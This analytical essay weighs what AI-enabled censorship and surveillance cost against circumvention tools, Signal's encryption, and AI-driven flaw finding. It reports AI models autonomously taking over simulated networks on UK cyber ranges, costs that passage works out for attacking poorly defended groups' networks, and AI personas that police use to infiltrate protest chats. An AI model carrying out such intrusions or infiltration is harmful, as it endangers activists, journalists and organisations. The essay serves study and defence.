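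One leaked document describes a system in 26 data centres in Myanmar that monitored 81 million simultaneous connections. If each connection took a kilobyte of records, the system would hold 81 gigabytes in memory, which fits in a single large server. The data centres matter because the traffic passes through them. After the system was installed, measurements showed that the circumvention tool Psiphon was barely usable in Myanmar between June 2024 and March 2025.

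Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6.9 million website names from the leak and tested which were censored. About 94 percent of the censored names, nearly 300,000, were absent from the two lists researchers most often use to measure censorship. All 6.9 million names would take up about 200 megabytes.

Kazakhstan was among Geedge's first customers, according to The Globe and Mail, and Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar followed. The company advertises more than 40 "global service providers" without naming them. In Pakistan, Geedge took over after the Western supplier Sandvine left, and reportedly reused some of Sandvine's hardware. Lantern concludes that a government can now buy a national firewall instead of spending years developing one. These customers lacked software and expertise, and none needed advanced AI chips.

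### What it costs to get round a filter

A circumvention service has to encrypt traffic, carry it, and hide its servers' addresses from the censor for long enough to be useful. Encryption takes little computing power. Ten million users who each send and receive 15 gigabytes a month generate 150,000 terabytes, an average of 460 gigabits a second. At an assumed 10 gigabits a second for each processor core, about 50 cores could encrypt it all, with a few hundred more for busy hours.

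Bandwidth costs more, and its price depends heavily on the supplier. At nine cents a gigabyte, a typical list price at the big cloud providers, those users' traffic would cost $13.5 million a month. Rented servers with a one-gigabit connection, at an assumed $50 a month each and 30 percent use, would carry the same traffic for about $77,000 a month, or $0.9 million a year. If the censor blocked every server's address once a week and each new address cost $3, replacing them would add about $240,000 a year. Russia's filtering budget is more than 200 times the total cost.

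Cheap hosts are also easier to block, since few important Russian businesses depend on them. Big clouds are harder to block because many such businesses do, which is what defeated Roskomnadzor in 2018. A free service must therefore choose between cheap bandwidth and bandwidth that the state is reluctant to block.

The Open Technology Fund, which also helps pay for free VPNs, has run into this problem. Reuters reported in September 2024 that the VPNs it supports had grown from about 9 million monthly users before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine to more than 46 million, and that American officials were asking cloud companies for cheaper bandwidth. Congress gave the fund about $43.5 million that year for all its work, or less than a dollar per user. In March 2025 the US government tried to end the fund's grant, but backed down after the fund sued.

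Tor, the best-known volunteer network, sends each user's traffic through three relays so that no single relay knows both who the user is and what site they are visiting. The Tor Project, the American non-profit that develops it, reported revenue of about $7.3 million for the year to June 2024, roughly a third of it from the US government. According to the project's statistics for 2025, about 8,000 relays carried some 300 gigabits a second for two to three million people a day. Each byte crosses three relays, so users' own traffic came to about 100 gigabits a second, a third of one percent of Russia's average traffic.

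Tor publishes the addresses of its ordinary relays, which makes them easy to block. It also has unlisted entry points for this reason, and a tool called Snowflake that lets volunteers share their connections from a web browser. Blocking one volunteer gains a censor very little, because thousands of others come and go every day. Even a large budget cannot easily buy such a changing supply of addresses, but volunteers cannot carry a whole country's video traffic.

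Satellite links bypass local operators. SpaceX doesn't sell its Starlink service in Russia, and a user needs a dish that costs hundreds of dollars and has a view of the sky. In Iran, people had smuggled in tens of thousands of dishes before the January blackout, but the authorities jammed signals and seized equipment. SpaceX says one of its current satellites can send 96 gigabits a second to the ground, so bandwidth is a smaller obstacle than customs checks and the risk of prison.

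Russia has so far put more legal pressure on providers than on users. Courts recorded 28 violations by internet providers between October 2025 and March 2026, some for letting traffic bypass the boxes, and proposed fines reach 4 million rubles. Since September 2025 courts have also been able to fine users for deliberately searching for material on the state's extremist list, and using a VPN to commit a crime counts as an aggravating circumstance. People also have trouble paying for and installing circumvention tools. In April 2026 Russia's four main mobile operators stopped letting customers top up their Apple accounts from their phone balances, partly to make VPN subscriptions harder to buy.

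### Machine learning on both sides

In January 2026 Roskomnadzor planned to spend 2.27 billion rubles on a traffic filter that uses machine learning, according to www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026). By November it had built the system, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026), which cites Forbes Russia. The official source, the "passport" (formal outline) of Roskomnadzor's digital transformation programme for 2026, with plans for 2027 and 2028, states only that the system supplements the existing boxes and runs a Russian-made model on the agency's own infrastructure.

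Specialists interviewed by Forbes Russia think the system can spot VPNs from packet size and timing, session length and server details. This takes little compute. A model that used 10 million operations to classify each of 37 million new connections a second would need the equivalent of one or two H100s, though its decisions would have to reach boxes all over the country. The whole budget would buy about 1,000 H100s at the price assumed for Iran's police machines, so most of it probably went on software and integration, or on hardware with plenty of spare capacity.

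False alarms are the harder problem. A VPN bundles everything its user does into one long connection, so perhaps only one new connection in a thousand is a VPN, even if millions of Russians use them. If a filter caught 90 percent of VPN connections and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of ordinary ones, as the Chinese rule would, about seven of every eight connections it flagged would be ordinary. Experts quoted by Meduza warned of erroneous blocks, especially in the early stages.

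A censor can do better by judging servers instead of connections. Thousands of people use the same VPN server, so weak evidence from each of them adds up, and the censor has to judge each server only once. A capable model could examine 100,000 suspicious servers a day, reading 20,000 tokens on each. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year. A better model might help a lot by noticing new ways of disguising VPN traffic before an engineer has written a rule for them.

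Circumvention developers can use the same models to compare their traffic with ordinary traffic and fix whatever stands out. Some of this work was automated before modern language models. In 2019, researchers at the University of Maryland published Geneva, a program that evolved new ways past censors by trial and error. AI could also speed up research on the censors themselves. The research group InterSecLab spent nine months indexing and translating the Geedge documents. If the documents average 3,000 tokens, a model priced at $10 per million tokens could read all 100,000 for $3,000, though people would still have to check the conclusions.

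No published measurement yet shows that Russia's new filter finds VPNs faster than the old one did. The number of blocked services rose 70 percent before the new system was ready, and Roskomnadzor's technical centre had already acknowledged AI work, which makes it hard to separate the old system from the new. AI has probably shortened the technical part of each round of blocking and evasion for both sides. But VPN developers still have to get their fixes to users whose app store no longer lists the app, and Roskomnadzor still has to learn which businesses a new rule would break.

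## Encrypted messaging and organizing: Signal

Russia's filters can recognise a messaging app and block it, but they can't read the messages. Signal, a free app from an American non-profit, encrypts every message end to end, so the phone network and Signal's own servers carry only scrambled data. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same method, the Signal Protocol, according to *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (Whittaker and Lund, 2023), an account of the app's finances by Signal's president and a colleague. More chips let a state transcribe more calls and monitor more cameras, but they hardly help it read these messages.

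### How long it takes to guess a key

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a long random number that only the two phones know. A modern phone can encrypt roughly a gigabyte a second, so a 200-byte message takes less than a millionth of a second. An eavesdropper without the key has to try one key after another until readable text comes out. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are $2^{128}$ possible keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

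Suppose the world has 50 million AI chips as powerful as an H100, which is a generous guess, and that each one tests 100 billion keys a second, which is probably more than it could manage. Trying every key would take

$$\frac{3.4\times10^{38}}{(5\times10^{7})\times(10^{11})} \approx 6.8\times10^{19}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{trillion years}$$

On average, the search would find the right key halfway through, after about a trillion years, nearly 80 times the age of the universe. Even if each chip could test one key per arithmetic step, at a million billion steps a second, the full search would still take about 200 million years.

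Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work. If the world's computing power doubled every year, it would take 41 years before all of it could search every 128-bit key within a year, and another 128 years before it could do the same for 256-bit keys. Moving from 128 to 256 bits adds about 40 percent to the phone's work per message. Signal already encrypts messages with 256-bit keys, but one of the steps by which two phones agree on a key is only about as strong as a 128-bit key.

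Having ten times an opponent's compute is a large advantage in the contests described earlier, but against a cipher it only lets an attacker search keys a little over three bits longer in the same time. The designer can cancel that advantage by adding four bits to the key.

### What Signal costs to run

Encryption takes so little computing that it adds very little to Signal's costs. In November 2023 Whittaker and Lund estimated that Signal spent about $14 million a year on infrastructure and $19 million on around 50 staff. The largest infrastructure cost was $6 million for the texts and calls that verify new users' phone numbers, which keeps out spam accounts. Servers cost $2.9 million, bandwidth $2.8 million and temporary storage $1.3 million. Voice and video calls alone sent about 20,000 terabytes a year, nearly twice the reported size of the Israeli archive, but Signal relays this data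 without storing it.

Whittaker and Lund expected Signal to need about $50 million a year by 2025, but its tax filings show slower growth. ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation* lists spending of $30.5 million in 2022 and $35.8 million in 2023. *SIGNAL TECHNOLOGY FOUNDATION*, in Impala's database of non-profits, lists about $38 million for 2024, so the forecast was too high unless spending rose by a third the next year. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), more than 100 million people rely on Signal, which makes the cost about 38 cents per person a year.

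| Activity | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Running Signal, including staff (2024) | $38 million |
| Storing the reported Israeli call archive | $2.8 million |
| Reading a billion posts a day with a small model | $11 million |
| Transcribing a million phone calls an hour with the slowest model | $22 million |
| Russia's filtering system (average of the 2027–29 draft budget) | $265 million |
| Analysing every American camera, with a small detector screening first | $410 million |

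Reading a billion posts a day costs about one cent a year for each Chinese internet user, far less than Signal spends per user. The comparison is inexact because most of the surveillance rows cover only computing, while Signal's figure includes salaries. Encryption protects people because no one can afford the computing needed to break it.

Money is a bigger problem for Signal than compute. It depends on donations, and in 2024 it spent almost $9 million more than it took in. Signal once needed nearly 600 servers, costing more than $2 million a year, to check which of its users' contacts were also on Signal without seeing their address books. Better algorithms and newer hardware cut the number of servers to about ten.

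Signal also has little user data to hand over. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes a demand from federal prosecutors in October 2026 for information on four phone numbers. Three had no Signal account. For the fourth, Signal supplied the account's creation time and the date it last connected. Microsoft, by contrast, had thousands of terabytes of other people's phone calls on its servers.

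### What a mathematical flaw would change

The trillion-year estimate assumes that an attacker has no better method than trying every key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how one of the company's models found a better method of attacking HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A signature proves who sent a message but does not hide its contents. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was a candidate in a competition that NIST, the US standards institute, is holding for signatures that will withstand quantum computers.

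Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK relies on. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. For the smallest version of HAWK, exploiting the symmetry cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of 67 million, from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as strong as their designers intended. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

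The attack did not make anyone's messages readable. No product used HAWK, and Anthropic says the attack does not affect other candidates or the wider family of methods HAWK belongs to, which includes the one Signal uses to protect messages against quantum computers. The same model improved an attack on AES, the cipher that protects Signal messages and most internet traffic, but only on a weakened version with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. That attack requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a thousand trillion years at a billion messages a second.

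But HAWK does show how a cipher could fail. If somebody found a flaw that in practice cut the strength of a 128-bit key to 64 bits, the 50 million chips would finish the search in about four seconds. If the flaw also halved the strength of a 256-bit key, the search would still take 2 trillion years, which is a good reason to use the longer key. An intelligence service could easily afford $100,000 per attempt to find such a flaw, and unlike Anthropic it would keep a success secret. In finding flaws, the quality of the model might matter a great deal and the number of chips very little.

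Nobody can say how likely such a discovery is. When asked in October 2026 whether AI's recent results in mathematics could break cryptography, Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, answered "I don't know" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). AES is less likely to be broken than the many ciphers that few experts have examined, because it has had 25 years of intense study.

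A flaw in the encryption would also expose old messages that a state had recorded. If an encrypted message takes up a kilobyte, a country's 100 million daily messages come to about 37 terabytes a year, which fits on two large hard drives. Signal changes the key with every message, which limits the damage if someone steals a key but does not help if the cipher itself fails. Since October 2025, Signal has mixed keys from two independent methods, one conventional and one designed to resist quantum computers. *Entries Tagged "Signal"* (2026), on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a researcher explaining that a message stays safe even if one method fails completely.

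Defenders can use the same kind of AI. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of computer-checked proof that Signal's code provides central guarantees of its protocol. Five people supervised the work, which took four weeks. When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, the system proved both versions insecure. It found no new bugs in the parts it covered.

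This kind of work can end the contest between attackers and defenders over a property, because a proof rules out every attack that would break the property it covers. But the proofs assume the ciphers are strong, so they would not have caught a flaw like HAWK's. They also leave out group chats, which organisers rely on heavily, as well as accounts linked to several devices and the code that generates keys.

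### Getting the messages without breaking the cipher

Every message is readable on the phones at each end, so a state that wants the contents targets those phones. Police can seize a phone and make its owner unlock it, as armed men did at Iranian roadblocks in January. Schneier's blog describes two other methods. The FBI recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app had been deleted, because the phone had stored the notification previews. Apple has since fixed this. Germany's customs service has connected a police computer to suspects' accounts through the feature that lets people read messages on a laptop. Officers need either brief access to the phone or a verification code, which they can get by tricking the user or intercepting a text.

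These methods take labour. If an officer needs four hours to obtain and copy a phone, 10,000 phones would take about 23 officers a year of work, and ten million would take 23,000. Reading the contents would cost far less than the officers' time. At five million tokens a phone, a small model would read all 10,000 for about $5,000. Spyware works without physical access to the phone, but the state has to get past the phone's defences.

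Scanning on the device would cover everybody at once. Each phone would check messages before encrypting them and report any that matched a list or that a classifier flagged. A model the size of BERT, the small language model that researchers tested on Weibo posts, needs about 10 billion operations for a 50-token message, roughly what a small camera detector uses on one image. The state would need no data centre, because the scanning would use citizens' own phones and electricity.

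A government that wants to scan encrypted messages needs power over the company that makes the app or the phone. In 2023 seven messaging services, including Signal and WhatsApp, warned that Britain's Online Safety Bill could force them to scan private messages. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said the app would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. An authoritarian government would probably welcome that.

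People may also install something similar themselves. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* reports Whittaker's argument that AI agents make encryption irrelevant. Agents need access to a person's messages and apps to be useful, so they read the text before the phone encrypts it or after it decrypts it. Nolan (2025), in *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, reports that she thinks this threatens the survival of apps like hers. She is right about agents that send the text to a company's servers, since police could then demand it from that company. An assistant that runs entirely on the phone adds much less risk.

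The state's cheapest method is to move people to a messenger it can read. A small model can screen a country's 100 million daily texts for $500 a day if it receives them unencrypted. China already has such a messenger in WeChat, and Russia hopes to achieve the same with Max. Getting people to switch is difficult because they don't want an app that their friends don't use.

Some attackers distribute convincing copies of Signal. Signal Plus Messenger, which Google removed from its store in 2023, spied on people who installed it, and the security firm ESET linked it to a hacking group aligned with China. A related app posing as Telegram had appeared in a Uyghur Telegram group. Signal Plus had only about 100 downloads from Google's store, so it may have spied on few people, but a few well-chosen targets can be enough for an attacker.

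### AI personas that join the group

Everyone in an encrypted group chat can read its messages, so a state can also read them by joining. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas in American cities. The personas build up posting histories over months, join the Signal and Telegram groups that organise protests, and report meeting places and unguarded remarks. Ball, a journalist who worked on the Snowden leaks, calls this a "near-future hypothetical" and argues that all the necessary technology already exists.

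Suppose a state wants a persona in each of 100,000 groups. A busy group might produce 500 messages a day of 50 tokens each, or 25,000 tokens. A persona that takes part has to reread the conversation often to decide whether to reply, so allow a million tokens a day, enough to read the whole day's discussion 40 times. At $1 per million tokens, the bill is

$$100{,}000 \times \$1 \times 365 \approx \$36.5\ \text{million a year}$$

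This is almost exactly Signal's entire budget. It would use about 1,500 H100s, assuming a model 25 times as large as the one in the camera estimates. The same coverage would take 10,000 officers if each could run ten accounts by hand.

A persona that only listens is far cheaper because it reads each message just once. A small model could do that for all 100,000 groups for about $91,000 a year. Accounts would not cost much either. *Signal Will Let You Sign Up Without a Phone Number* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Signal is testing a $3 option to register without a phone number. If groups rejected nine personas in ten, getting into all 100,000 would take a million accounts, which would cost $3 million.

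Police can already buy a small version of this. 404 Media reported in April 2025 that the company Massive Blue was selling AI personas to American police, including one posing as a college protester, and that an Arizona county had signed a $360,000 contract. The work had not led to any known arrests.

Getting in is the hard part, and it depends mostly on the size of the group. If a share $p$ of all members are personas, the chance that a group of $n$ people contains at least one is

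$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one in every 200 members is a persona, a group of ten has a 5 percent chance of containing one, a group of 200 has a 63 percent chance, and a group of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance. The actual risk in small groups is lower, because their members usually know each other. Large groups were never secret, since any member could forward a screenshot, and movements often don't need them to be. In September 2025, young Nepalis used a public Discord server with more than 100,000 members to debate who should lead an interim government.

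Organisers can announce protests in large groups and plan them in small ones, adding only people a member has met. Signal lets two users compare a code to check that no one is intercepting their conversation, but the code can't show whether the other user is human. Even the suspicion that a group contains an AI persona may damage trust, because such a persona is more like an informer than a camera, and in Xu's experiment informers were the bigger threat to trust.

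### AI help for organisers

Opponents of a regime can buy the same tokens. A million people each using 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words, would use 20 billion tokens a day. With a small model at $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year, less than 2 percent of Signal's annual cost. At $1 per million tokens, it would cost $7.3 million a year. Running the small model at this volume would take about 12 H100s, or a few dozen to allow for busy hours.

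That would pay for translation, leaflets, legal questions and summaries of long discussions. The uses that activists have documented are more modest. *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) lists several, including the work of HURIDOCS, a group that uses AI to sort and check evidence of human-rights violations. After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, journalists there presented the news through two AI-generated newsreaders so that no real presenter could be arrested. The volunteers who tried to unmask ICE agents in 2025 used AI to reconstruct faces, with the errors described earlier.

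Cevallos also mistakenly counts Signal's encryption as a use of AI. His list mixes AI with ordinary security software, so it probably overstates how much activists were using AI by early 2025.

Cevallos works for CANVAS, an organisation that trains non-violent movements. CANVAS surveyed activists and partners around the world, and about 97 percent wanted to learn more about using AI in their work. People in touch with a training organisation are likely to say this, but the result also suggests that many didn't yet feel competent. Cevallos writes that activists are held back by limited funding, outdated tools and insufficient training, and that help often reaches them a year or more after a technology becomes widely available.

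Compute is a small part of that shortage. If one trainer could support 1,000 people and cost $10,000 a year, trainers for a million users would cost $10 million a year, about 14 times the bill for the small model. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, find that authoritarian states already have a "power surplus" and that mainstream machine-learning research pays little attention to tools for resisting them. They want researchers to work on privacy protection, on explaining what AI systems do, and on tools that help people mislead surveillance. Better tools would help, but people would still need training to use them.

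Organisers also have good reason not to paste their chats into a chatbot. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, says people who can't assess the risk should avoid using cloud AI tools on their messages. Marlinspike told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI companies score users' activity for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers, and he called this the largest machinery of mass surveillance in history. He runs a competing service, Confer, and his claim is hard to test. But an AI company that stores conversations can be forced to hand them over, whereas Signal could provide only two dates.

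There are some ways round this. Marlinspike says that only the user can read a conversation on Confer, and that the big AI companies could offer the same. Apple's system for handling complex requests is also designed so that Apple can't see them. A group with a gaming computer can run an open-weight model at home and send nothing out, but the model will be weaker. Serving a million people would be easier with a few dozen GPUs in a friendly country, but a regime that blocks VPNs could block that service in the same way.

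## Breaking into devices and defending them: Claude Mythos and its successors

Because Signal encrypts messages in transit, the phones at each end are the weak point. Unless the police can seize a phone or trick its owner, they need a flaw in its software to get in. Such a flaw is a vulnerability, and a working attack that uses it is an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix.

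Searching for software flaws is a contest, unlike transcribing phone calls, because a flaw is useful to an attacker only until the maker fixes it. A hacking unit with a two-year-old model will mostly find flaws that the big software makers have already fixed.

### A model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because it considered the model a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic does not name, also got access. Anthropic promised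 up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, well above the $10 that the surveillance estimates assume for a capable model.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Even if they had used every credit by then, they had spent under $10,000 in credits per flaw. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project and said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now the slow part. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

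### How large the advance was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and assessed finding flaws separately from building exploits. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

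The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

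An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit for it, whereas a defender can repair the flaw without building an exploit. If older and cheaper models are already good at finding flaws, a defender who lacks the best model can still do much of the job. But the defender may find a flaw, wrongly decide that nobody could exploit it, and leave it unrepaired. That happened with PHP, the programming language behind most websites, as described below.

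### Britain's simulated company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must take over without human help. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

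GPT-5.5 did about as well within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved an industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the improvement on The Last Ones from three successes to six could be luck, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before.

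Both ranges were weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many good defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had taken over the range in every completed run. The costs and times come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

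| Model on Zero Energy | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

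Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with security staff on duty might notice an intruder within 15 hours. But many newspapers, charities and opposition parties have nobody on duty, and their networks are probably easier to break into than Zero Energy. At the median cost, attacking 1,000 of them would take $168,000 of computing. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $1,700.

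Irregular, a security company, reports more mixed results on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, which it defines partly as the ability to build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. AISI says its own results support the rating.

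More spending does not always make up for a weaker model. A 100-million-token test on an AISI range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the closed model. But extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy.

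### Firefox's jump in repairs

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has some of the best evidence on defence. Firefox 148, released in February, fixed 22 security flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). HEAL Security's *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about 20 times its 2025 monthly average of 21.

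According to VPN Central's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April*, outsiders reported 41 of the remaining bugs, and Mozilla found the other 111 with Mythos Preview, other models and older methods. The outside reports alone were nearly twice the previous monthly total, so people outside Mozilla were also searching harder.

Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. A single large batch of repairs can't show this, because it reflects how hard Mozilla searched and is little evidence of how many flaws remain. A steady fall in new discoveries while the search continued at the same intensity would be better evidence. A strong model found almost nothing left in curl, which is encouraging, but curl is tiny compared with a browser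 or a phone's operating system.

Repairs also take people's time. Mozilla writes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports were mostly plausible nonsense, quick to produce and slow to check. The reports are now much better, but someone still has to review them. If each of April's 423 repairs took 20 hours of engineering, they would have occupied 53 people for the month. Mozilla has that many engineers, but a messaging tool maintained by two volunteers does not.

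### The race to repair PHP

About 70 percent of websites run on PHP. The security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several flaws in it in 2024, which stayed unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. Earlier this year a team at the security company Calif, with some AI help, built working exploits and reported them to the PHP Foundation. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, adds that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug since 2024.

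Word of the PHP flaws leaked before the patches were ready. PHP released emergency patches on October 21, four days after Amazon recorded an attempted attack (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Many operators spent that day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had worked. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

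The feared wave of break-ins did not happen. By the next day the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. On October 26, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Defenders avoided mass exploitation partly because they patched quickly and partly because the exploit was difficult. Attackers with a stronger model might have overcome that difficulty.

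Opposition news sites and human-rights groups often use WordPress, which runs on PHP, and their servers may hold subscriber lists and messages from sources. If half of these sites that were still unpatched installed a patch each week, about 5 percent would remain unpatched after 30 days. A security service with a list of the sites it cares about can keep checking them until it finds an unpatched one.

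### Whether defenders must outspend attackers

Defenders benefit from scale because one repair protects everyone who installs it. A browser maker with 200 million users that spent $20 million a year on finding and fixing flaws would pay 10 cents a year per user. Attackers also benefit from scale, because one exploit works on every unrepaired copy.

Pessimists argue that a defender must keep outspending anyone who wants to get in. AISI's April tests give this argument some support. Mythos Preview got further with larger budgets, up to the tests' limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected the gains to continue beyond it.

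A crude model, with invented numbers, helps to show when each side is right. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and each side searches with equally good models. Measure spending in units, where one unit finds about 63 percent of the flaws and each further unit finds 63 percent of those still missing. If the defender spends $D$ and repairs everything it finds, and the attacker spends $A$, the attacker can expect to hold

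$$20 \times (1-e^{-A}) \times e^{-D}$$

flaws that the defender has missed.

| Defender's spending | Attacker's spending | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.1 |

In this model, a defender who has searched only lightly for vulnerabilities is at risk, especially from a richer attacker. But a defender who has searched thoroughly loses almost nothing to an attacker with ten times the budget. How much the defender needs to spend therefore depends more on the program than on the attacker's wealth.

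The result depends on the two models being equally good. If only the attacker's better model can find five of the 20 flaws, the attacker keeps those five however much the defender spends. A lead in model quality therefore matters more here than in surveillance. Each new software release also adds flaws, but the maker can search the code before publishing it, when attackers usually can't see it. Many Glasswing partners now do this with Mythos Preview.

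Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a reason for pessimism that the model leaves out. He argues that software gets a clear signal when an attack succeeds but often gets none when a defence does (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders also have to work on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each step, so defence takes managers' time and involves risk as well as using tokens.

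Attacks rose later than patches did. When Chismon wrote in September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true in early November, after a month in which the Linux kernel, the core of most servers and of Android phones, received more than 1,000 security patches (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

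Those attackers used freely available hacking software with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A regime therefore doesn't need a frontier model to get into badly maintained devices.

### Old phones

The repairs help only people who install them. Dissidents often use old or cheap phones whose makers have stopped sending updates. A phone too old for Firefox 150 would lack hundreds of repairs, and each published repair gives attackers a clue to a flaw they can still exploit on that phone. A burst of repairs can therefore leave the owners of old phones worse off.

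Old phones also endanger their owners' friends, because a state that breaks into one phone can read the whole group chat. If one phone in five is out of date, the formula used earlier for AI personas gives a group of ten an 89 percent chance of including at least one such phone. Cutting the share to one in 20 reduces that chance to 40 percent. At an assumed $200 for a used phone with several years of updates left, replacing 10,000 phones would cost $2 million, half of what Anthropic donated to open-source security groups.

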